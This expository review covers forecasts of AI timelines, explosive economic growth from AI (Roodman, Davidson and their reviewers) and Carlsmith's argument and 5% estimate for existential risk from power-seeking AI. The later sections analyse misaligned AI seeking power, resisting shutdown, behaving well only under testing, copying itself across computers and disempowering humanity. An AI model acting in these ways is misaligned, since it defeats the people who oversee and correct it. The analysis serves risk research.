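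A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called the whole approach "useless" and argued that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that one can read the formula without trials, as a probability distribution over the total time, research or compute that AGI will take. This removes the need to identify a first trial, but someone still has to decide how wide the distribution should be, and the evidence for that is the same four weak comparisons.

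The prior's most obvious limitation is that it deliberately ignores what AI systems could do in 2020. They could not run a company or conduct scientific research on their own, so the prior gives too high a chance of AGI in the first few years. Ruling out AGI by the end of 2025 lowers Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Other evidence, including surveys of AI experts, suggested higher probabilities than his. He advised readers to rely less on the prior the more they trusted such evidence.

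## Whether AI could cause explosive economic growth: the Roodman and Davidson reports

Cotra defined a transformative model as one that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would therefore also be strong reasons to doubt that anyone will build such a model this century. Roodman's and Davidson's reports are both relevant to whether growth will stay near that rate.

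### Roodman's model of the past

Roodman measured the economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. His figures start in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. They end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures are largely estimates of population.

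World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. The simplest equation for this kind of acceleration is:

growth rate of output = *s* × output<sup>*B*</sup>

If *B* is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate *s*. If *B* is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's report, estimated *B* at 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

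This is why output reaches infinity in a finite time. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6 years. The times keep shrinking in the same proportion, so even an endless series of doublings has a finite total:

20 ÷ (1 − 0.683) ≈ 63 years

History is less regular than this, so Roodman added random shocks, using mathematics that economists had developed to price financial options. A shock such as a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which then affects all later growth. In one of 20 simulated histories, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. The real figures mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations.

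In Roodman's simulations starting from 2019, the chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, although he had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The median explosion date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. These figures allow for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

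Roodman's test suggests the model is at least incomplete. He fitted it to the figures before a given date and checked how well it predicted the next one. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the earlier pattern implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

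Roodman also warned against taking his model's prediction of infinite output literally. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. Innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not very large output. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model's explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than recent history suggests and could move sharply in either direction. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion, if one came.

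### Why growth stopped accelerating

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether gross world product (GWP) could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He called this "explosive growth" in a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

Davidson first had to explain why growth had stopped accelerating. In the richest countries, output per person has risen by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. He argued that people used to have more children when output rose. More people produced more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop. In a related objection, a reader of Roodman's report pointed out that a similar model of population had stopped fitting the data about two centuries ago.

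A standard equation shows why the loop matters:

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>*a*</sup> × *L*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. The exponent *a* is about 0.4, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because it is like building and staffing a second copy of every factory. Doubling technology as well quadruples output, because every factory can use the same idea at once. If all three grow when output grows, growth accelerates.

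The result is different if the number of workers is fixed. Suppose that each dollar of capital initially yields 40 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment adds 10% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 5% a year at first. But doubling capital multiplies output by only 2<sup>0.4</sup>, a 32% increase, so the yield per dollar falls. Once it reaches 20 cents, investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops with output at about 1.6 times its starting level.

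Only better technology can keep such an economy growing. If *A* improves by 1.2% a year, output growth settles at 1.2% ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 2% a year. Technology also depends on people to do the research. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson noted that the most plausible models need an exponentially growing population to sustain steady growth, since new ideas become harder to find. He therefore thought that, without major advances in AI, growth was more likely to slow this century than to continue at 2%.

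### What changes if AI can do the work

If AI systems and robots can do everything workers do, investment can create more labour as well as more machines. The equation becomes *Y* = *A* × *K*, and the growth of capital is:

growth of capital = (share of output invested × *A*) − share of capital that wears out

The yield on capital no longer falls as capital accumulates, and each improvement in technology now raises the growth rate itself.

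AI can also do the research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how quickly research was becoming harder in the United States, and their estimate implies that after technology doubles, the same percentage improvement takes about 8.6 times as much research as before. It would be hard to increase the number of human researchers that fast, but AI researchers can be added as quickly as the economy can build and run them.

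The table continues the example above, with the same rates of investment and wear. It assumes that AI replaces all labour at the start, that the amount of AI research grows in step with capital, and that technology initially improves by 1.2% a year.

| Years after full automation | Output per dollar of capital | Growth of capital | Growth of technology | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 | 5% | 1.2% | 6% |
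| 37 | $0.80 | 15% | 3.3% | 18% |
| 50 | $1.60 | 35% | 8.1% | 43% |

Growth passes 30% after about 46 years, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The delay depends on the starting values and would be much shorter if AI labour were cheap from the outset. Davidson found that growth could take a few decades to reach 30% in the models he studied, though he expected it to happen within years.

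Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of work, but not necessarily to replace people completely. He examined a model in which people and capital share the work of production and research. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate, growth in this model accelerates without limit only if capital's share of income rises above about 75% in both activities. The share was about 40%, and he thought it unlikely to rise that far within a couple of decades. He put more weight on models that divide the economy into many tasks, in which growth depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks.

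### How Davidson reached about 30%

In the main text of his report, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. In an appendix, he gave his own estimate of about a 30% chance that output per person would grow by more than 30% a year for over a decade, starting before 2100.

He put the chance of a "virtual worker" by 2080 at 45%. This meant AI able to do any task that a top human worker could do remotely. He thought there was an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen obstacle would then prevent it:

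0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 27%

Davidson put the total probability of explosive growth close to 30%, including a small chance that it would come from some other cause. He gave about 40% to growth slowing, 25% to growth continuing at roughly its recent rate, and 8% to a smaller acceleration. He said that on a different day his estimate for explosive growth might have been anywhere from 15% to 60%.

The 45% came mostly from Cotra's framework, which Davidson gave 70% of the weight, although he used a probability closer to her cautious estimate than to her main one. His result is therefore not independent support for her forecast. Its narrower contribution is that, if someone builds AI of this kind, standard growth theory gives no strong reason to rule out the growth that Cotra's definition requires.

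### A century and a half of steady growth

According to Davidson, no country has ever grown faster than about 10% a year, and China came close only by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Economists who forecast growth to 2100 also expected rates far below 30%. In the most thorough survey he found, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Davidson considered this the most compelling evidence for the conventional view. But the survey included no questions about AI, and it gave the experts growth figures only for the 20th century.

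He replied that anyone who had ruled out unprecedented growth in the past would have been wrong. By his figures, growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then more than 150 years to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%.

Davidson published eight reviews of the report, most of them by economists. One, by Benjamin Jones, objected to this use of ratios. If early growth was closer to zero, the historical increase was far more than tenfold, and the same argument could justify expecting 300% growth. He thought the past showed only that growth could rise by about three percentage points. He also stressed how extreme the forecast was, since growth of 30% a year for 25 years would make people about 700 times richer.

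Davidson agreed that the objection weakened his argument, but he thought the precedent was still a reason not to dismiss 30% growth merely because it sounded absurd. An economist in 1600 could have rejected 3% growth on the same grounds. This is a fair defence of keeping an open mind, but it is little help in estimating how likely 30% growth is.

The early data may not show a gradual acceleration, since they are also consistent with slow, steady growth until about 1500 followed by a single long transition to the modern rate. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, had studied the figures at greater length than Davidson and disagreed with him about whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Davidson cited other evidence from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for about 10,000 years. The larger a region's initial population,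 the more advanced its technology was by 1500, without exception. This is what one would expect if more people produce more ideas, but five regions are a small sample.

Davidson also adjusted Roodman's model, which implied that growth should already have been about 7% in 2019. His version started from the actual recent rate and gave more weight to recent changes in growth. This moved the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to 2093, with a 15% chance that growth would never reach that rate. The adjusted model still treats population as if it responded to output, so even the later date is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the original forecast was to such adjustments.

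### Slow tasks that limit the whole economy

The economists emphasized Baumol effects most, named after William Baumol. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its goods become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Most of their spending then goes to things that are still hard to produce, so progress in those areas determines overall growth.

Jones gave the example of farming. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half the economy to a few percent. He expected AI to run into similar limits. Self-driving cars would save labour, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse.

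Dietrich Vollrath, another economist who reviewed the report, explained the point by noting that overall productivity growth is an average across products, weighted by how much people spend on each. If productivity doubles every year in one product and never improves in another, spending shifts towards the second, and overall growth falls towards zero. Explosive growth therefore depends on both how much and how widely AI raises productivity.

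Davidson accepted that a few essential tasks could prevent explosive growth. For example, if machines make bread and cheese instantly, cheese sandwiches can still be made only as fast as someone can assemble them. But AI that could do every task would remove this bottleneck. Growth could also keep accelerating if AI took over an increasing fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

Some work might stay with people because customers want a human carer, priest or athlete. Davidson doubted that this alone would stop explosive growth. In the model behind the objection, the share of spending on human work eventually approaches 100%, so governments would spend almost nothing on automated military technology. He found it hard to believe that every country would give up power in that way.

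He also replied that growth could be very fast before the slow tasks became a serious constraint. He and Jones tried to estimate how much growth was possible before that point. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used what he understood to be a standard value for how easily people substitute one good for another, and found that output would quadruple.

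Even Davidson's figure supports only a short boom. At 30% annual growth, output quadruples in a little over five years and grows nearly 14-fold in ten. By the same formula, a 14-fold increase would require AI to become infinitely productive at almost three-quarters of tasks. Moving the displaced workers into the remaining tasks would help, but the calculation shows how much of his forecast depends on nearly complete automation.

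### Harder ideas, slow experiments and political resistance

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that automating research need not cause explosive growth. In one of their models, AI does all the research but people still produce all the goods. If ideas become harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth slows despite the growing number of AI researchers. Davidson replied that AI able to do all research would probably work out how to automate production, in which case growth would accelerate no matter how hard ideas became to find. Such automation is plausible for work that depends mainly on software, but less certain for work that needs new machines and physical testing.

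Experiments can take time no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Jones noted that if AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one. Davidson listed other possible constraints, including the supply of materials, regulation, and the time people need to adjust. He answered that large economies had already grown by 10% a year, that some businesses grow by 30%, and that populations of living things can grow even faster. These examples show that rapid growth is physically possible, but a growing business can hire workers and buy equipment from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

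Jones also expected political resistance. Doctors, lawyers, public employees and the owners of existing equipment would have reasons to block technology that made them redundant. Davidson thought this could cause significant delays but would not stop growth permanently, because if a single region allowed full automation, its economy would eventually dominate world output or lead others to follow.

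Davidson wrote that he had done "very little research" on these bottlenecks, but his estimate depends heavily on them. He put the chance that one would prevent explosive growth at 25%. Raising that to 75% would lower the 27% in his calculation to 9%. The reviewers mostly objected to this part of the argument, where his equations were least helpful.

### Later arguments and the growth figures

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* introduced a 2023 review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered whether AI could make advanced economies grow about ten times as fast as they do today. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how far physical bottlenecks would slow production. Open Philanthropy funded their work and Davidson gave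 feedback on it, so their agreement with him is only modest additional evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) judged both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who had both reviewed Davidson's report, surveyed the wider economic literature. In many of the models they covered, growth becomes much faster once capital can easily replace labour, and wages may then shrink to a negligible share of income. The survey sets out the conditions for these outcomes but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it doesn't settle the disagreement among Davidson and his reviewers over whether AI will meet those conditions.

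Baumol effects remained central to the debate. Nostalgebraist argued that Epoch AI's later GATE model excluded them by assumption, because it treated everything people consume as effectively one product. Others replied that AI need not improve every industry equally if it improves the slowest ones enough. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reported that some studies had found sizeable productivity gains among workers using AI. Gains in particular jobs do not settle the argument, since farming and computing also became far more productive without speeding up overall economic growth.

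Vollrath later questioned whether growth was the right measure. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, people might grow the same amount of food on a tenth of the land. The change would be enormous and would greatly benefit the environment, but agricultural output would not grow. AI could therefore transform the world without causing 30% growth, though this would not meet Cotra's definition.

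World output was still growing by about 3% a year in the mid-2020s. To reach 30% by 2043, the median date in Roodman's model, the growth rate would have to double about every five years. The economist William Nordhaus searched US data up to 2014 for early signs of explosive growth, such as rising productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests pointed against an explosion, and the other two suggested a date around 2100.

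Nordhaus's results made Davidson more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040, but hardly changed his view of the second half of the century. He expected signs of explosive growth to appear first in the economic value of machine learning, then in the wider technology industry, and only later in national statistics. Growth of 3% is therefore good evidence that an explosion has not begun, but weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all human work.

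## Which AI systems would be dangerous: Carlsmith's definition by capability, planning and strategic awareness

Davidson's growth models treat AI as labour that people can use, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems that might work against the people who built them. An AI system that pursued the wrong goal and understood that people would want to interfere might try to stop them. A nuclear meltdown also does great damage, but the plant doesn't try to stop anyone from containing it.

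Carlsmith called the systems that could behave this way APS systems, after three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

### The three properties

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. An AI that could run a research programme better than any scientist would qualify, but AlphaGo would not, because beating everyone at Go brings little power. The system may consist of many smaller ones, but together they must automate the task almost completely. Carlsmith includes this property because people could easily contain a weak system that sought power.

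Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo plans in this sense because it looks ahead and chooses moves that lead towards a win. A thermostat does not, although it reliably keeps a room at one temperature. Nor does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it produces the text to achieve some objective. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, because its long and flexible StarCraft strategies might not involve representing distant consequences. Planning matters to the argument because power is mostly useful as a means to something else, and systems that plan choose means to their objectives.

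A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their environment. It could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 lacked it too, although they plan. A system without strategic awareness might have a reason to seek power but never recognise that reason.

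### What the definition leaves out

Much of the earlier writing about AI risk concerned superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Carlsmith set a lower threshold because narrower systems can also be dangerous. A system good only at hacking could copy itself across many computers, and one good only at biology could design a virus. His definition also includes some systems too weak to threaten humanity, even in large numbers. He accepted this drawback because he doubted that any capability threshold would include every dangerous system and no others.

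Carlsmith based his idea of planning on what people ordinarily do, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. He did not assume that an advanced AI maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a numerical value and always picks the action with the highest average value. A system counts as a planner if describing it that way predicts its behaviour well enough, even if its goals are short-term or change with the circumstances. It doesn't have to be able to modify itself or learn after training.

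The argument therefore does not depend on a sudden takeoff or a single AI that dominates the world. It could also apply if competing companies develop many systems over years, none of them superintelligent, and enough of those systems seek power at people's expense.

This flexibility could make the argument misleading, and Carlsmith listed unclear concepts of planning and agency among the most likely reasons it would be. Someone might show that AI systems plan in a loose sense, then draw a conclusion that holds only for planning in a stricter sense.

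### From planning to seeking power

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. Such behaviour resembles an employee stealing from the company in pursuit of a different aim, rather than one failing at the job by giving a bad presentation.

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. Suppose an AI that runs an electrical grid is meant to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. The result could be serious, but the operators could replace the system. The AI would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal from the grid.

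Carlsmith argued that misalignment tends to lead to power-seeking. He thought people should expect a system to seek power, unless something prevents it, if three conditions hold: the system is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, more power would help it achieve that objective, and its model of the world allows it to recognise this. This is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals includes survival, keeping one's current objectives, better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources.

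Carlsmith's example from existing systems was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. This shows that AI players can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. It is weaker evidence about planning, because it is unclear how much these players planned.

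One objection is that many intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replied that power usually takes a lot of effort to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. The reply is reasonable, but it means that whether an AI sought power would also depend on its opportunities and on what else it valued. Carlsmith acknowledged that training might produce systems that never consider seeking power, but he suspected this would be difficult, because such a system would have to keep overlooking a useful option it could understand.

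### Full and practical PS-alignment

Carlsmith called a system "PS-aligned", short for power-seeking aligned, if it does not seek power in misaligned ways. A fully PS-aligned system would not seek power this way in response to any input that the laws of physics allow, while a practically PS-aligned system only has to avoid it on the inputs it actually receives. For example, an AI that would seize a bank's computers if it learned of a certain security flaw, but never learns of it, is practically but not fully PS-aligned. Inputs are information that arrives through the intended channels, so a system can be fully PS-aligned even if rewriting its internal values would make it seek power in misaligned ways.

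Practical PS-alignment prevents a catastrophe, and it demands much less than a complete match with human values. A cleaning robot can do its job without sharing its owner's politics. Designers can also rely partly on limiting what a system can do or making cooperation its best option. A company can safely hire a contractor who cares only about his own income if it pays him for his work and keeps him away from its bank account.

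These precautions become less reliable as the contractor, or the AI, gets better at evading them. Full PS-alignment would be safer because no one would have to predict which situations the system will meet.

Testing has a similar weakness, because a strategically aware system may behave well only while it is being tested. The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered a simple form of this problem in simulated organisms. He measured how fast each mutant replicated in a separate test environment and deleted those that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and start again afterwards. Selection can therefore defeat a test even when the organisms don't understand what they are doing, and a capable planner could also defeat one deliberately.

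### Whether anyone needs to build such systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a future in which AI automates nearly everything without a powerful general agent. Separate systems would translate, design, drive or prove theorems, and others would develop new services on request. He argued that self-modifying general agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond this, and that separate components are easier to test and to check against one another.

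Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that AI might not need planning or strategic awareness, noting that people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He still expected strong incentives to build APS systems, mainly because tasks such as running a company or a research programme require choosing actions for their consequences in a complicated world. Planning might also be a by-product of the most efficient training methods, or emerge in systems trained for something else.

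Dividing the work among several systems may not avoid the problem either. In Carlsmith's example, one system proposes business plans, a second predicts their earnings, a third checks whether people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them has to be an APS system, but together they plan strategically. Drexler himself saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought people would probably build general agents unless someone prevented it. His model therefore gives more reason to think dangerous agents are avoidable than to think they are unlikely.

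Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, thought Carlsmith's conditions made planning sound more optional than it is. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that any AI able to design complex machinery that works in the real world must already be planning. Suppose engineers want to build a tiny factory out of proteins and train a model to predict the position of every atom. Most of the atoms don't affect whether the factory works, so the model uses most of its capacity on the wrong details. A successful system has to concentrate on the few that do, and Soares counts that as planning in pursuit of an objective.

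Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether this kind of planning would carry over to seeking power. A squirrel stores nuts for the winter without being able to consider other ways of surviving it. He called such behaviour "sphexish", after a wasp known for its rigid routines. If an AI could design advanced machinery just as inflexibly, the argument for power-seeking would not apply to it. Soares agreed that such a method would be the best way known to protect the world, but did not expect it to be feasible. Neither had evidence from a system that could do this kind of engineering.

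Soares also said that strategic awareness did not matter much. He was thinking partly of AI that people might use to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic system, and he gave about even odds that such AI would need strategic awareness. Carlsmith replied that he was concerned with the dangerous systems, which need strategic awareness to see that power is useful. Soares accepted that the dangerous systems would probably have it, so they disagreed mostly about which systems the concept should cover.

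### How much power a system would want

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows that many agents would pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but that is no reason to expect it to take over the world.

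Thorstad also examined a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which seems to give the argument a mathematical basis. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and shutting down is best in only two of them. With nine states in the room, shutting down is best in only a tenth of the possible assignments. In this sense, most sets of goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

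Thorstad replied that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training will produce. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old woman crossing the street, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. The count also depends on how the options are described. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could only count sheep, the same theorem would imply that most goals favour going there. These are strong objections to using the theorem as a forecast.

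Thorstad's evidence about training is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But Carlsmith had already distinguished between understanding what people want and pursuing it for its own sake, and a good answer in conversation is mainly evidence of understanding. Carlsmith's argument also requires only that some deployed systems seek power and that their combined effects are catastrophic, whereas Thorstad asks for a reason to expect this of a wide range of agents.

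Carlsmith had already conceded part of this point in a February 2025 essay, where he wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work. An AI may have some reason to seek power but stronger reasons not to. Whether it seeks power depends on what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, what it would lose by failing, whether it objects to the steps involved, and how good its best legitimate option is.

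Suppose a successful attempt to seek power is worth 10 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth −5, and the best legitimate option is worth 2. Seeking power is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 47%. If the AI also dislikes the deception involved, which lowers the value of both outcomes by 3, the chance has to be above 67%.

These obstacles nearly disappear for a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways, because it would have little risk of failure and could choose a route it had no objection to. The argument for power-seeking is therefore harder to make in a world of gradual progress and many AI systems, which the 2021 definition allows for. But Carlsmith did not consider that world safe, because people who depend on some powerful AI systems to restrain others could lose control if the systems cooperated or all stopped following instructions.

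### How far present systems qualify

Current AI agents come much closer to the definition than GPT-3 did. An agent that finds a bug, changes the code, runs a test and revises its approach is planning in roughly Carlsmith's sense, at least within that task. Carlsmith judged in 2025 that existing agents already met many of the conditions for power-seeking that concern agency and motivation, but he added that a language model may be able to produce plans without a plan driving what it does. Many useful tasks are too short for large-scale power-seeking to help with them, although helping a company grow over five years might be long enough.

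Current models also have much of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires. They learn from huge amounts of text about computers, companies and governments, and they can explain why more computing power or avoiding shutdown would help an agent. The definition also requires that they use this knowledge when choosing their own actions, and it is harder to tell how consistently they do that.

Advanced capability is the hardest property to judge from test results. A system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove has surpassed the best humans at part of scientific research, but the definition requires almost complete automation of a task that brings power. Hacking is a narrower task than research, so a system could meet this requirement through hacking first, without matching people at anything else.

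A system could meet all three conditions without being misaligned. Carlsmith pointed out that a perfect butler also plans with strategic awareness. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (October 2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way, and reported that systems might not yet be goal-directed enough to do so. The review predates the agents that Carlsmith assessed in 2025.

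## From six premises to a 5% risk: Carlsmith's estimate and its reviewers

AI systems that fit Carlsmith's definition can disempower humanity only if people build them, use them and then fail to stop them. Carlsmith broke this sequence into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome.

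| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all the premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
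| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

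Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. He called the numbers unstable and the premises too imprecise for a prediction market, but thought rough figures would help people disagree more productively than phrases like "significant risk" would.

### The reasons behind the numbers

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for feasibility on expert opinion, his own impressions and Open Philanthropy's earlier work on timelines, so it is not independent of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. He did not defend the estimate in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own.

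Carlsmith gave strong incentives a probability of 80% because he expected many valuable tasks to require planning and strategic awareness. He used "incentives" broadly, so that if people want tables and flammable ones are the most efficient to make, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though buyers would prefer safe ones. The other 20% mostly covers worlds where specialised systems, or networks that don't really plan, do nearly all the work. One later critic misread it as the chance that nobody tries to build AI agents. Carlsmith did not specify how strong the incentives had to be, which makes the premise hard to check.

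Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult but was much less sure that practical PS-alignment would be, so he gave the alignment difficulty premise a probability of only 40%. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system that deceived its developers would have to care about being deployed, expect to gain from it, and escape detection by people looking for deception. Developers would also face lawsuits, regulation and personal danger if they released something unsafe. But they might overestimate their control over a very profitable system, or release one they knew to be risky because a competitor was about to.

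Carlsmith gave high-impact failures a 65% probability if alignment is difficult in this sense, because someone would then probably be building systems that are tempting to deploy but would misbehave. He was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the least responsible developers to put pressure on the rest. But companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

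Damage of $1 trillion also falls far short of humanity losing control of the future. Carlsmith cited an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the pandemic came nowhere near disempowering humanity. He put the probability of disempowerment at 40% because a world that had already failed to prevent such large accidents would be in serious trouble but might still recover.

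Carlsmith had thought least about the final premise. He doubted that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and create a good future without us. A program designed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even if it learns what people mean by "good". He worried that people would lose the chance to decide whether to share power with AI. He thought sharing power might eventually be the right choice, and he did not claim that humans have a permanent right to rule over AI.

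### How much each number matters

Doubling one of the six probabilities doubles the result. If alignment difficulty were 80%, the total would be about 10%. But no single change can raise the total above about 13%, which is the result of making either alignment difficulty or disempowerment certain. Making feasibility certain gives 8%. Anyone who puts the risk above 50% must therefore disagree with Carlsmith about several premises, or expect catastrophe by a route he left out.

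Small disagreements in the same direction also compound. Raising the probability of every premise except catastrophe by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering them by ten gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate itself moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

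He had two more general doubts. The argument described one very specific way the future could go, and he thought such detailed visions usually turn out wrong. He also worried that he discussed AI mostly with friends and colleagues, many of whom he knew because they shared his concern. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but had no precise way to do so.

Carlsmith called the estimate a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. A developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system outside the APS definition might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The true risk could still be below 5% if his probabilities for the premises are too high. The estimate also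 leaves out people using obedient AI to do terrible things. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%.

### Warning shots and correction

Carlsmith's estimate would be much higher if he had expected people to do nothing about early failures. With the probabilities of high-impact failures and disempowerment both set to 100%, it would be about 20% instead of 5%. Most of the difference comes from the chance that people would notice AI systems seeking power and stop them, which he called correction.

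Some cases of misaligned power-seeking would be easy to correct. If a laboratory noticed that its system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it could shut the system down, but a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove. Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging when someone will catch them, so people would probably see misaligned power-seeking first in systems they could control. Carlsmith called these incidents warning shots.

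Even a capable system would face obstacles. It might need money, computing power, factories or human helpers, and a large manufacturing operation is hard to hide. Some research requires slow physical experiments. By the time such systems existed, people would also have better defences, including other AI systems. After a serious accident, governments might ban some uses of AI or negotiate treaties. Carlsmith noted that nuclear accidents had led some countries to build far fewer reactors, and that people had largely refrained from cloning humans.

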